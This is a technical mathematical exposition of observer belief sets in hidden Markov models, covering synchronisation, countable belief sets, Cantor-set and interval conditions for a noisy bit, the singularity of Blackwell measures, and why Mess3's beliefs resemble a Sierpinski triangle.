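The Random-Random-XOR process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR (0 if the bits are equal, 1 if they differ). It has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two that record the first bit, and two that record the upcoming XOR. Shai and colleagues, who trained a transformer on this process as well as on Mess3, report that an observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the hidden state.

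Listing the beliefs by hand confirms the count. The observer starts from π, which gives probability 1/3 to the state before the first bit and 1/6 to each of the others. The table shows how many new beliefs appear at each length.

| Symbols seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New beliefs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Only five of the 36 beliefs recur, and they are the corners of the four-dimensional simplex. In the other 31, the observer does not yet know where the groups of three symbols begin.

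The shortest synchronising words have four symbols. In one of them, 0010, a group cannot start at the first symbol, because 001 breaks the XOR rule, or at the second, because 010 also breaks it. A group must therefore start at the third symbol, so the last two symbols, 1 and 0, are the random bits and the next symbol must be 1.

A run of 0s, by contrast, obeys the rule wherever the groups begin. From the second 0 onward, it sends the observer around a cycle of three beliefs. With the states in the order given above, and the state that records a 0 listed first in each pair, these are

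(1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4, 0) and (2/5, 2/5, 0, 1/5, 0).

The observer leaves this cycle at the first 1. Going once around it has a probability of 1/4, so long stays are rare.

### Certainty that is only approached

Some unifilar models have no synchronising word. The Alternating Biased Coins process alternates between two coins, and its hidden state is which coin comes next. Suppose one coin gives a 1 with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Both coins can produce both symbols, so no string rules out either coin as the first. The two possible starting states also never lead to the same current state, because the coins swap at every step.

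The evidence still accumulates, with each symbol multiplying the odds that a particular coin went first by either 3 or 1/3. The odds are therefore always a power of 3. Each symbol favours the true answer with probability 3/4, so after 20 symbols, typically about 15 favour the true answer and 5 favour the wrong one. This gives odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. If the two coins had the same bias, the symbols would provide no evidence and the observer would stay at (1/2, 1/2).

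Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, proved that the observer's average uncertainty about the state also shrinks exponentially toward zero in every finite epsilon-machine without a synchronising word. The belief set of a finite epsilon-machine is therefore never fractal. It consists of the corners, which the observer either reaches or only approaches.

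With the alternating coins, the observer passes through infinitely many beliefs but never reaches either corner. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020) counts a belief as recurrent only if its probability stays positive as the number of symbols grows. None of this observer's beliefs meets that definition, because the odds eventually move past each power of 3 and never return to it. The corners belong to the belief set because the belief keeps returning to their neighbourhoods.

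A source that picks one of two biased coins at the start and tosses only that one also produces infinitely many transient beliefs. The belief again approaches a corner, but the initial pick determines which one, so the long-run distribution can differ between runs. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) studies such mixtures of processes. When the components are finite epsilon-machines, mixing them leaves their recurrent states essentially unchanged and adds only transient ones, sometimes infinitely many.

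The exponential decline in uncertainty requires hidden states that differ in the probabilities they give to future outputs. The Noisy Period-2 process, another example from Travers and Crutchfield, alternates between always emitting a 1 and emitting the result of a biased coin toss. Their model of it has four states in a cycle, although two would be enough. After seeing a 0, the observer knows that the model has just tossed the coin, but not which of the two coin-tossing states it was in. From then on, the belief alternates between (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The belief set is finite but contains no corners, and the observer never learns the state but predicts as well as if it did.

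### Constant maps

The map f_z is constant if the rows of T^(z) are all multiples of a single row. In that case, seeing z leads to the same belief whatever the observer believed before. If this holds for every symbol, the belief depends only on the latest symbol, and there are no more recurring beliefs than symbols.

Mess3 has this property at x = 1/3, for any value of α. The transition step then turns every belief into the uniform one, and the three possible results of the evidence step for α = 0.6 are

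(0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

Each of the three beliefs occurs a third of the time. They differ only about the current state, which does not affect what follows. Every symbol has probability 1/3 at every step, as with a fair three-sided die, so the epsilon-machine has a single state. Jurgens and Crutchfield instead describe this case as a collapse to a three-state model.

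The maps of Mess3 are also constant at α = 1, but in this case because each symbol determines the hidden state, so the three beliefs are the corners of the triangle. These beliefs do give different predictions about future symbols, unless x is also 1/3.

### Coinciding maps

At α = 1/3, every Mess3 state emits each symbol with probability 1/3, so the output is again a sequence of fair three-sided die rolls. The symbols carry no information about the state, so the evidence step changes nothing and all three maps are the transition step η → ηT. An observer who starts from the uniform belief stays there. For any other starting belief, the distance to uniform shrinks by the factor ζ at each step. At x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, and about 0.25% of the original deviation is left after ten symbols. As long as x is above 0, so that the hidden state can change, the belief set is therefore a single point,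 the centre of the triangle.

Any small departure from either of these two lines, x = 1/3 and α = 1/3, is enough to produce infinitely many beliefs, if x and α are strictly inside their ranges. The resulting sets look different, however:

- At x = 0.33 and α = 0.6, the belief set consists of three tiny clusters, one near each of the three points above. In the cluster for symbol 0, the probability of state 0 is between about 0.599 and 0.603. The maps are almost constant, but they send beliefs to three separate places.
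- At x = 0.15 and α = 0.34, all the beliefs are near the centre, and every probability is between about 0.326 and 0.348. The maps still shrink differences only by a factor of roughly 0.55, but they are almost the same map, so their images overlap heavily.

Jurgens and Crutchfield distinguish the two collapses because the fractal dimension falls smoothly to zero as x approaches 1/3 but drops abruptly when α reaches 1/3.

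### The Simple Nonunifilar Source

A countably infinite belief set can arise when one symbol has a constant map and another does not. The Simple Nonunifilar Source has two states, A and B. In A, it always emits a 1, and it then stays or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. In B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with probability 1/2 each. The matrices are:

- T^(1) has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2).
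- T^(0) has rows (0, 0) and (1/2, 0).

The model is not unifilar, because a 1 emitted in A can accompany either a stay or a move. Let η be the probability of A. A 0 always leaves the model in A, so it resets η to 1. Jurgens and Crutchfield call a symbol with such a constant map a synchronising symbol. After a 1, the unnormalised probabilities of A and B are η/2 and 1/2, and dividing by their sum gives

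η' = η / (1 + η)

Each observed 1 adds 1 to the reciprocal of the belief, since 1/η' = 1/η + 1. Starting from the reset, the beliefs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with η = 1/(n + 1) after n consecutive 1s. The stationary distribution gives η = 1/2, which is already on the list, so no belief is transient. The sequence converges to 0 but never reaches it. After 99 consecutive 1s, the observer still gives state A a probability of 1%.

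These beliefs all predict different futures. The next symbol is a 0 with probability (1 − η)/2, which is 0 right after a reset, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on toward 1/2. The source therefore has two hidden states, but its epsilon-machine has infinitely many causal states.

The Blackwell measure has a simple formula here. The chance of seeing at least n consecutive 1s after a reset is (n + 1)/2^n, the product of the probabilities of the individual 1s. These numbers add up to 4 over all n, so the observer holds the belief 1/(n + 1) in a fraction

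(n + 1) / 2^(n+2)

of all steps. The fractions for the first four beliefs are 1/4, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/8. Beliefs of 1/11 or less occur in only about 0.6% of steps. Blackwell's entropy integral becomes a sum over these beliefs and gives 0.678 bits per symbol. Shannon's formula, applied to the two hidden states, gives 0.5 bits, which is too low because the model is not unifilar.

Other probabilities change the spacing of the beliefs. Let the model leave A with probability p and leave B with probability q. After a 1,

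1/η' = [(1 − q)/(1 − p)] (1/η) + q/(1 − p)

If p is larger than q, the reciprocal grows exponentially and the beliefs approach 0 much faster than in the case above. If p is smaller than q, the beliefs approach 1 − p/q, so even an endless run of 1s leaves the observer unsure of the state.

Jurgens and Crutchfield also give a three-state model whose beliefs form a sequence of points in a triangle. The sequence starts at one corner and approaches the midpoint of the opposite side along a straight line. Two of the states have equal probability everywhere on this line, and merging them gives the Simple Nonunifilar Source with p = 2/3 and q = 1/2.

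With a reset symbol and two or more other symbols, each finite string of the others after a reset gives a possible belief. There are countably many finite strings, so the observer can hold only countably many beliefs once a reset has occurred, but the limit points of those beliefs can form an uncountable set. The Blackwell measure gives no weight to limit points outside the countable set of beliefs, because the last reset was always finitely many steps ago.

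The belief set is countable here because the reset is perfect. Jurgens and Crutchfield add a transition that lets the source emit a 0 in A and move to B. A 0 then no longer reveals the state, so the belief after it depends on the belief before it.

The table lists the belief sets of the main examples, along with the number of transient beliefs for an observer who starts from π.

| Mechanism | Example | Transient beliefs | Belief set |
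|---|---|---|---|
| A string reveals the state | Even Process | 2 | 2 corners |
| A string reveals the state | Random-Random-XOR | 31 | 5 corners |
| Evidence accumulates without end | Alternating Biased Coins | infinitely many | 2 corners, never reached |
| Every map is constant | Mess3 at x = 1/3, α = 0.6 | 1 | 3 points inside the triangle |
| All maps coincide | Mess3 at α = 1/3, x > 0 | none | the centre of the triangle |
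| One symbol resets the belief | Simple Nonunifilar Source, p = q = 1/2 | none | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and the limit point 0 |

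## When beliefs leave gaps and when they fill an interval

For a single bit observed through noise, one inequality determines whether the beliefs form a fractal or fill a solid interval.

Suppose that a hidden bit flips with probability p at each step, and the observer then receives a report of its value that is wrong with probability e. Both p and e lie strictly between 0 and 1/2. Values above 1/2 add nothing new, because relabeling the two reports turns e into 1 − e, and relabeling both the bit's values and the reports at every second step turns p into 1 − p. Engineers use this model as a benchmark for algorithms that remove noise from data.

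### The update in log-odds

Let η be the probability that the bit is 0, and let r = η/(1 − η) be the odds. The odds that a report is right are a = (1 − e)/e. In the evidence step, a reported 0 multiplies r by a, and a reported 1 divides r by a. Each report therefore adds log a to log r or subtracts it.

The transition step comes first. It multiplies the difference between η and 1/2 by 1 − 2p, which changes the odds from r to

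τ(r) = ((1 − p)r + p) / (pr + 1 − p)

The transition step moves the log-odds toward zero without changing their sign. Even an observer who was certain of the bit has odds of only (1 − p)/p afterward, so no number of agreeing reports can bring the belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

The full update is log r' = log τ(r) ± log a. For e = 0.2, the odds that a report is right are 4 to 1, so each report shifts the log-odds by log 4, or about 1.39.

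### The gap condition

The most extreme beliefs come from endless repetition of one symbol. During a long run of 0s, the odds converge to a value R at which each report restores exactly what the transition step takes away, so that R = aτ(R). Multiplying out gives

pR² − (1 − p)(a − 1)R − ap = 0

and R is the positive solution. A long run of 1s leads to 1/R. Let I be the interval between these two extremes, which contains every recurring belief.

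Now consider where the belief can be just after a 1. The highest possible odds of a 0 belong to an observer who had already reached R. The transition step takes R to τ(R) = R/a, and the report divides by a again, so this observer ends at R/a². By symmetry, the lowest possible odds just after a 0 are a²/R. The two images of I are therefore

- from 1/R to R/a² after a 1,
- from a²/R to R after a 0.

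There is a gap between them if R is less than a², the odds an undecided observer would reach after two reports of 0 about a bit that could not change. The gap therefore exists when even an endless run of 0s is weaker evidence than two such reports.

The left side of the quadratic equation is negative for odds between 0 and R and positive above R. So R is less than a² exactly when the left side is positive at a². Substituting a² for R and dividing by a(a − 1) gives

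p(a² + a + 1) > (1 − p)a, or p(a + 1)² > a

Since a + 1 = 1/e, this simplifies to

p > e(1 − e)

For e = 0.2 the threshold is 0.16. The table shows the probability of a 0 on either side of it.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All recurring beliefs | 0.075 to 0.925 | 0.036 to 0.964 |
| Latest report was a 1 | 0.075 to 0.435 | 0.036 to 0.629 |
| Latest report was a 0 | 0.565 to 0.925 | 0.371 to 0.964 |
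| Between the two images | gap from 0.435 to 0.565 | overlap from 0.371 to 0.629 |

The threshold e(1 − e) is always below 1/4, so beliefs leave gaps at any noise level if the bit flips at least a quarter of the time. As e approaches 0, the threshold also approaches 0, so nearly every flip probability leaves gaps.

### A Cantor set or a solid interval

A gap between the two images implies gaps at every scale. No recurring belief lies in the central gap, so none lies in the images of that gap under the two maps, or in the images of those images. At p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the map for 0 takes the central gap to the interval from 0.774 to 0.824, and the map for 1 takes it to the interval from 0.176 to 0.226. The permitted intervals have a total length of 0.85 at first, 0.72 after removing the central gap, and 0.62 after removing its two images. The maps distort intervals by a limited amount, so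 each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining length, and the total length approaches zero. The remaining points form a Cantor set, which is uncountable, has gaps between any two of its points, and has zero length.

The best-known Cantor set comes from removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Jurgens and Crutchfield get this set from a two-state model that outputs a series of coin tosses, because both of the model's maps are linear. The noisy bit's maps are slightly nonlinear, so its gaps don't all remove the same fraction of a piece.

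If there is no gap, the two images together cover I, so I satisfies the self-covering equation. Only one closed set can satisfy that equation, so the belief set is the whole of I. This is still true at the threshold, where the images meet only at the point 1/2.

In *Derivatives of Entropy Rate in Special Families of Hidden Markov Chains*, Han and Marcus proved that the belief set is either a Cantor set or a closed interval, even when the bit flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 with different probabilities. The condition for gaps is still that the highest belief after a 1 lies below the lowest belief after a 0.

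### What separates histories

In the symmetric case, the gap contains 1/2, so it exists exactly when the latest report always determines which value the observer considers more likely. At p = 0.2, an observer who sees a long run of 0s and then a 1 gives 0 a probability of only 0.435, because the bit changes often enough that one new report outweighs all the earlier ones. At p = 0.1, the same observer still gives 0 a probability of 0.629, and considers an error in the report more likely than a flip.

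When the hidden state flips often, old evidence quickly loses weight, and clear reports push beliefs far apart. Together, these effects keep beliefs that follow different latest reports in separate parts of the interval. If flips are rare and reports are noisy, the ranges of these beliefs overlap, because old evidence keeps much of its weight and a new report adds little.

When there are gaps, a single exact belief determines the entire sequence of past reports. Suppose p = 0.2 and the belief is about 0.6. This belief lies in the upper image, so the latest report was a 0. Undoing that update gives a belief of about 0.12, which lies in the lower image, so the report before it was a 1. Repeating these steps recovers earlier and earlier reports, provided the belief is known precisely enough.

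When the range of beliefs possible after a 0 overlaps the range possible after a 1, an observer's history can't always be recovered from their belief. At p = 0.1, an observer with belief 0.125 who sees a 0 and an observer with belief 0.875 who sees a 1 both arrive at exactly 0.5. Their histories differ in at least the latest symbol, but they now make the same predictions about the bit. At this setting, the belief is at least 0.724 after two 0s in a row and at most 0.276 after two 1s, so every belief in the overlap comes from a history whose last two symbols differ.

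Whether two maps overlap also depends on which beliefs they are applied to. Jurgens and Crutchfield illustrate the problem with the images of the whole simplex, which include beliefs the observer never holds in the long run. For the noisy bit, these images overlap whenever p is below e. At p = 0.18 and e = 0.2 they overlap, but the images of I do not, and the belief set is a Cantor set. The usual technical requirement, the open set condition, allows for this because it requires only some open set that every map sends into itself and whose images under different maps are disjoint. The interior of I is such a set here.

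### How often the belief visits each part

The belief set can be a poor guide to the Blackwell measure. When p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the belief set is a Cantor set. If one report in a million fails to arrive, a missing report becomes a third symbol, whose map is the transition step alone. This map takes I to the interval from 0.245 to 0.755, which covers the central gap. The three images now cover I, so the belief set is an interval. But the belief lies in the old central gap only when the latest report is missing, which is at most one step in a million, so a plot of a few thousand beliefs would almost certainly still look like the Cantor set.

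The Blackwell measure is *absolutely continuous* if it has a density, as a normal distribution does, so that every set of zero length has zero probability. It is *singular* if all its probability lies on a set of zero length. For the noisy bit it must be one or the other, because if it were a mixture, each part, rescaled to have total probability 1, would be a long-run distribution, and the model has only one. Han and Marcus also showed that no single belief has positive probability, so if the measure is singular, it is spread over uncountably many beliefs.

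In the gap case the measure is always singular, because the whole belief set has zero length. Han and Marcus showed that each piece of the set has the same probability as the string of symbols that leads to it. The pieces for the last two reports at p = 0.2 and e = 0.2 are:

| Last two reports, older first | Range of beliefs | Width | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.075 to 0.176 | 0.101 | 0.304 |
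| 0, 1 | 0.226 to 0.435 | 0.209 | 0.196 |
| 1, 0 | 0.565 to 0.774 | 0.209 | 0.196 |
| 0, 0 | 0.824 to 0.925 | 0.101 | 0.304 |

The outer pieces are half as wide as the inner ones but have more probability, so the belief falls in them about three times as often per unit of width. This unevenness recurs at every scale.

### Singular measures on a solid interval

Unevenness can make a measure singular even without gaps. If a biased coin picks the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, giving 0 with probability 0.7, every subinterval has a positive chance of containing the number. But with probability 1, 70% of the number's digits are zeros, and the set of all such numbers has total length zero.

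The measure that describes the distribution of beliefs can also be singular, and a counting argument shows when. Let H be the entropy rate of the reports in bits. Of the 2^n strings of n reports, about 2^(nH) account for nearly all the probability, and each of these confines the belief to a small interval. If the intervals shrink faster than their number grows, their total length goes to zero, and the measure is singular.

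How fast they shrink depends on the slope of the maps. For the noisy bit, the slope of the map for symbol z at belief η is

(1 − 2p)e(1 − e) / p_z(η)²

where p_z(η) is the probability of seeing z. An expected report therefore brings nearby beliefs closer together than a surprising one does. At p = 0.1 and e = 0.2, a 1 that arrives after a long run of 0s even moves nearby beliefs apart, by about 67%. Averaging the logarithm of the slope over a long sequence gives the number of bits by which each report narrows the interval:

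χ = −log₂[(1 − 2p)e(1 − e)] − 2H

This is the negative of the system's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby points separate. The measure is singular if H is less than χ, or equivalently if

3H < −log₂[(1 − 2p)e(1 − e)]

At p = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the right side is 2.966, so the measure is singular if H is below 0.989 bits. The next report differs from the latest one with probability 0.356, so an observer who remembers only the latest report has 0.939 bits of uncertainty about the next. Using the whole past cannot increase the average uncertainty, so H is at most 0.939 bits. The Blackwell measure therefore has no density, even though the belief set at this setting is a solid interval. The total length of the typical intervals shrinks by at least about 10% with each report.

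Some cases can be settled without any estimate, because a binary symbol has at most one bit of entropy. This bound makes the measure singular whenever (1 − 2p)e(1 − e) is below 1/8. The condition holds for every flip probability if e is less than about 0.146. It also holds everywhere on the boundary p = e(1 − e), where the product becomes p(1 − 2p), which is below 1/8 because p is below 1/4. So as p falls below the gap threshold, there is always a range where the interval has no gaps but the measure is still singular.

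*Stationary measures for projective transformations* (Pollicott, Bárány and Simon, 2012) showed that the Blackwell measure is singular across a region of the (e, p) plane by comparing H with χ. The ratio H/χ is also an upper bound on the measure's dimension, and overlap can make the dimension smaller than this bound.

### When a density exists

If H is greater than χ, there are enough typical strings to cover the interval many times over. This does not guarantee that the distribution of beliefs has a density, because many strings could lead to the same few beliefs and leave the rest of the interval nearly unvisited.

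The limit of very noisy reports shows how this could happen. As e approaches 1/2, each report shifts the log-odds by a tiny amount, and for such small log-odds the transition step is almost exactly multiplication by λ = 1 − 2p. Measured in units of log a, the belief becomes

±1 ± λ ± λ² ± λ³ ± …

where the signs record the reports, latest first. If the signs are independent fair coin tosses, the distribution of this sum is called a Bernoulli convolution, and mathematicians have studied it since the 1930s. Paul Erdős showed in 1939 that it is singular when λ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At that value 1 = λ + λ², so the signs + − − and − + + contribute exactly the same amount. The eight strings of three symbols then give only seven values, and such coincidences multiply as the strings get longer.

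Coincidences of this kind require special parameter values. A proof that a density usually exists must show that these values are rare, and the main tool for this is transversality. When e is fixed, the belief produced by each infinite past changes with p. Transversality requires that if two pasts with different latest symbols produce the same belief at some p, their beliefs cross there at a rate above a fixed minimum, which is the same for all such pairs. No such pair can then stay close over more than a short range of p. Averaged over p, the beliefs from different pasts spread out, and the measure has a density for almost every p at which H exceeds χ, meaning that the exceptions have a total length of zero.

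In *On the absolute continuity of the Blackwell measure* (2015), Bárány and Kolossváry used this method to find parameters for which the noisy bit's Blackwell measure has a density. They worked where the overlap is weak, so that only histories whose last two reports differ can lead to the same belief. They relied on a general theorem by Bárány for systems with place-dependent probabilities, but its proof turned out to contain a serious error.

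Bárány, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Typical absolute continuity for classes of dynamically defined measures*, restored the 2015 result with a new proof. Earlier transversality theorems did not apply because they kept the probability of each string of reports fixed, whereas changing p changes these probabilities as well as the beliefs. The new proof bounds how quickly these probabilities can change with p, then considers only typical strings, for which the averages H and χ are already accurate.

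The proven region includes a triangle in the (e, p) plane with corners at (0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 0.205) and (0.37, 0.225), excluding the edge at e = 0.5, where reports carry no information and the belief settles at 1/2. At e = 0.45, for example, the measure has a density for almost every p between about 0.213 and 0.240. The theorem does not identify the exceptions, so it cannot confirm a density at any particular p.

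Much remains open outside this region. At e = 0.4 and p = 0.05, H is at least 0.976 bits, because even an observer who knew the previous value of the bit would be that uncertain about the next report. This makes χ at most 0.26, so H is almost four times as large. A density seems very likely there, but the 2021 theorem also requires transversality, which nobody in this line of work has established for such slow flipping. For Bernoulli convolutions, Pablo Shmerkin proved that the set of exceptional values of λ has dimension zero, which is much stronger than proving it has zero length. Bárány and colleagues note that no comparably strong result was known for curved maps like those of belief updating.

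### More symbols and more states

With two states and two symbols, the set of beliefs is either a Cantor set or a solid interval, because the two images of I together contain both its ends and so either leave one gap or cover I. This need not hold with three symbols, since two of the images can overlap while a gap separates them from the third.

With three states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, where overlap and holes can occur together. Each map in the earlier chaos game shrinks the triangle by a factor of 1/2. If the factor is below 1/2, the three copies are disjoint. Above 2/3, they cover the whole triangle. In between, neighbouring copies overlap at the sides but leave a hole in the middle. There are therefore two thresholds instead of the single one in the two-state case, and a plot that shows overlap may still show a set full of holes.

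As with the noisy bit, an exact belief still reveals the entire past if no two maps send recurring beliefs to the same point.

The counting argument for singularity also generalises. With N hidden states, the map for z changes small volumes near η by the factor |det T^(z)| / p_z(η)^N. If det T^(z) has the same size for every symbol, the Blackwell measure has no density on the simplex whenever

(N + 1)H < −log₂|det T^(z)|

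For N = 2 this is the noisy bit's condition. For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, each determinant is 0.00726, and the right side is about 7.11. The left side is 4H, which is at most 4 log₂ 3, or about 6.34, because there are three symbols. The measure is therefore singular, whether or not Mess3's copies overlap. The converse is harder to extend, because the theorem of Bárány and colleagues applies only to maps of an interval, and a belief about three states has two coordinates.

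## Why Mess3 resembles the Sierpinski triangle

A plot of Mess3's beliefs can look like a Sierpinski triangle with its sides pressed in. Each figure comes from three maps, and each map shrinks the whole figure into a copy near one corner. The figures differ because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed symbol, which bends the copies in Mess3.

### Three symbols, three corners

Mess3's rules treat all three states alike. If we swap the labels of states 0 and 1 and of symbols 0 and 1, the model stays the same. The map f_1 is therefore f_0 with coordinates 0 and 1 swapped in both the input and the output, and f_2 is related to each of them by a similar swap. This gives the belief set the full symmetry of an equilateral triangle.

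When α is above 1/3, a symbol is evidence for its own state. When x is below 1/3, the model is more likely to stay in its state than to move to any particular other one. If both hold, a run of 0s pulls the belief toward corner 0. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the belief approaches V_0 = (9/11, 1/11, 1/11), the point found earlier. A run of 1s leads to the matching point V_1, and a run of 2s leads to V_2. Every recurring belief gives each state a probability of at least 1/11, so the whole belief set fits inside the triangle with corners V_0, V_1 and V_2.

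Updates take straight lines to straight lines, so f_0 takes this triangle to a smaller triangle, which we can find by updating the corners. V_0 stays where it is. For V_1, the transition step gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and weighting by the chance of emitting a 0 gives (0.12, 0.12, 0.04), or

(3/7, 3/7, 1/7)

after rescaling. By symmetry, f_1 takes V_0 to this same point. The small triangles for 0 and 1 therefore meet at exactly one point, and so do the other two pairs. In the Sierpinski triangle, neighbouring copies also meet at one point, the midpoint of a side.

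The copies in Mess3 meet in the same pattern as those in the Sierpinski triangle, so each point of the triangle can be matched to the belief with the same address. A point where two copies meet has two addresses, but both give the same belief. The matching is one-to-one and takes nearby points to nearby beliefs, so at this setting Mess3's belief set is a Sierpinski triangle that has been stretched unevenly without tearing.

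### How dividing bends the copies

Each of the three copies in the Sierpinski triangle is half as tall and half as wide as the whole. In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the small triangle at V_0 is 54% as tall as the large one but only 39% as wide. The small triangles meet inside the large triangle instead of on its sides, at a depth of one-fourteenth of its height.

To see where the distortion comes from, consider a belief that mixes two others, η and θ, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Updating the mixture on symbol z gives

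f_z(λη + (1 − λ)θ) = μ f_z(η) + (1 − μ) f_z(θ)

where μ = λp_z(η) / (λp_z(η) + (1 − λ)p_z(θ)).

The result lies on the line between the two updated beliefs, but the weights shift toward whichever original belief gave z the higher probability. For example, a 0 has probability 0.44 at V_0 and 0.28 at V_1, so observing a 0 moves the point halfway between V_0 and V_1 to a point 61% of the way from f_0(V_1) to V_0.

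A map that keeps the weights, so that μ always equals λ, is affine. Affine maps can shrink, rotate, shear and shift a figure, but they take midpoints to midpoints. The maps of the chaos game are affine. Belief updates are in general only projective, which means they keep straight lines straight but may not take midpoints to midpoints, just as a photograph of a tiled floor taken at an angle shows equal tiles as different sizes.

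### Which updates are affine

An update map f_z is affine only if it is constant or z has the same probability at every belief.

Suppose f_z is affine. Then for any beliefs η and θ, mixing them with weight λ and with weight μ must give the same result after the update. This means that

(μ − λ)(f_z(η) − f_z(θ)) = 0

so either μ = λ, which requires p_z(η) = p_z(θ), or f_z(η) = f_z(θ). Any two beliefs must therefore agree on the probability of z or go to the same place.

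Now suppose the probability of z depends on the belief. Then some beliefs η and θ assign z different probabilities, so f_z maps both to one point c. Any third belief assigns z a different probability from at least one of them, so f_z maps it to c as well. The map is therefore constant. If some beliefs assign z probability zero, the same proof works for the others.

The probability p_z(η) is an average of the hidden states' chances of emitting z, weighted by η. It is the same at every belief only if every hidden state emits z with the same probability. If a model's maps are all affine and none is constant, this must hold for every symbol. The symbols are then independent, so past symbols don't help predict later ones. In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability of a given symbol varies between 0.28 and 0.44 over the belief set, so the symbols are not independent and the copies are bent.

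### A machine with an exact Sierpinski triangle

Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a family of three-state models whose beliefs form exact Sierpinski triangles. One parameter, s, sets how strongly the maps shrink, and another, a, sets how often each symbol occurs. For s = 2 and a = 1/6 the matrices are:

- T^(0) has rows (1/6, 0, 1/6), (0, 1/6, 1/6) and (0, 0, 1/3).
- T^(1) has rows (1/3, 0, 0), (1/6, 1/6, 0) and (1/6, 0, 1/6).
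- T^(2) has rows (1/6, 1/6, 0), (0, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/6, 1/6).

The published formula for T^(2) has a misprint that makes its second row (0, 1/6, 0). The probabilities of leaving the second state would then add up to only 5/6.

Every row of every matrix sums to 1/3, so each symbol has probability 1/3 whatever the state. The model in effect runs the chaos game on its hidden state. At each step it draws a symbol at random, then either stays in its current state or jumps to the state assigned to that symbol, with probability 1/2 each. The assigned state is the third for 0, the first for 1 and the second for 2. The observer sees the symbol but not whether the model jumped, so the belief moves exactly halfway toward the assigned state's corner.

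Adding the three matrices gives a probability of 2/3 for staying in a state and 1/6 for moving to each of the others. Mess3 has the same transition probabilities at x = 1/6, so the hidden states of the two models follow the same Markov chain. The models differ in how their symbols relate to those states. In Mess3, the symbol depends on the state the model has just entered, so knowing the state helps to predict later symbols. In the Sierpinski machine, the symbol influences the state, but no symbol depends on the state.

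The Cantor machine, the coin-tossing model mentioned earlier, does the same with two states. Jurgens and Crutchfield allow it a biased coin and any degree of shrinking. With a fair coin and shrinking by a factor of 3, its matrices are:

- T^(0) has rows (1/6, 1/3) and (0, 1/2).
- T^(1) has rows (1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/6).

If η is the probability of the first state, observing a 0 changes it to η/3 and observing a 1 changes it to (η + 2)/3. These two maps shrink the unit interval onto its left and right thirds, so the belief set is the standard Cantor set. Both symbols have probability 1/2 at every belief.

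### Beliefs that a predictor does not need

An optimal predictor always assigns each symbol probability 1/3 for the Sierpinski machine and 1/2 for the Cantor machine, so it needs only one state for either. The fractal therefore comes from the chosen model rather than the output.

Mess3's fractal, by contrast, also appears in the next-symbol forecasts. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, symbol z has probability 0.26 + 0.22η_z. If the three probabilities for each belief are plotted as a point in a triangle, the points form a copy of the belief set shrunk to 22% of its size. Any optimal predictor must produce these forecasts, even if it doesn't use hidden states.

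There is a general test for needless beliefs. An observer with belief η gives a string z_1 … z_n the probability

ηT^(z_1) ⋯ T^(z_n)**1**

For each string, multiplying the matrices by the column of ones gives a single column of numbers. Two beliefs give the same forecasts if multiplying them by each of these columns gives the same results. If the model has N states and N of the columns are linearly independent, different beliefs always give different forecasts. Only strings shorter than N need to be checked. In the Sierpinski machine, every column is a multiple of the column of ones, so all beliefs give the same forecasts. In Mess3, the three columns for single symbols are already linearly independent, except when α = 1/3 or x = 1/3.

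The columns are dependent only if the matrix entries satisfy exact equations, so the probability that a model with randomly chosen entries has needless beliefs is zero. Jurgens and Crutchfield also consider such cases rare. But such models are easy to build on purpose, so a fractal belief set alone is not evidence of a complicated process.

### Mess3 across its parameters

The copies in Mess3 do not always meet at single points. For α above 1/3 and x below 1/3, the calculation used for the noisy bit shows when they do. Let r = 2α/(1 − α), the factor by which a symbol raises the odds of its own state against another, and let R be the odds of state 1 against state 0 after an endless run of 1s. The transition step lowers these odds to

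τ(R) = ((1 − 2x)R + 2x) / (xR + 1 − x)

and another 1 restores R, so R = rτ(R). As before, the copies meet when R = r². Substituting r² for R and solving for x gives

x = α(1 − α)/(1 + α)

For α = 0.6 the threshold is exactly 0.15. Above it, the copies are separate and the latest symbol always identifies the most likely state, as with the noisy bit. Below it, the triangles around the copies overlap.

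The table shows the formula's results for four settings. Jurgens and Crutchfield give α = 0.79 and x = 0.11 as an example without overlap, and Farrugia-Roberts trained transformers at α = 0.85 and x = 0.05.

| α | x | Value of x at which copies touch | Highest probability of one state | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.974 | overlap heavily |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.818 | touch at single points |
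| 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.093 | 0.958 | are separate |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.989 | overlap near their tips |

When the state rarely changes, evidence builds up over many steps, so the belief set reaches almost to the corners and its copies are large. At α = 0.6 and small x, Jurgens and Crutchfield find that the beliefs fill nearly the whole triangle and are concentrated at its corners. As x rises, the set shrinks, until only three points are left at x = 1/3. Above that value, it grows into a fractal again. The hidden state is then less likely to stay the same than to move to either of the other two, so the transition step turns the figure upside down as well as shrinking it.

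If α is below 1/3, a symbol is evidence against its own state and pushes the belief away from that state's corner. For example, when α = 0.01 and x = 0.01, a 0 nearly rules out state 0. The belief set fills the triangle at this setting, with moderate overlap.

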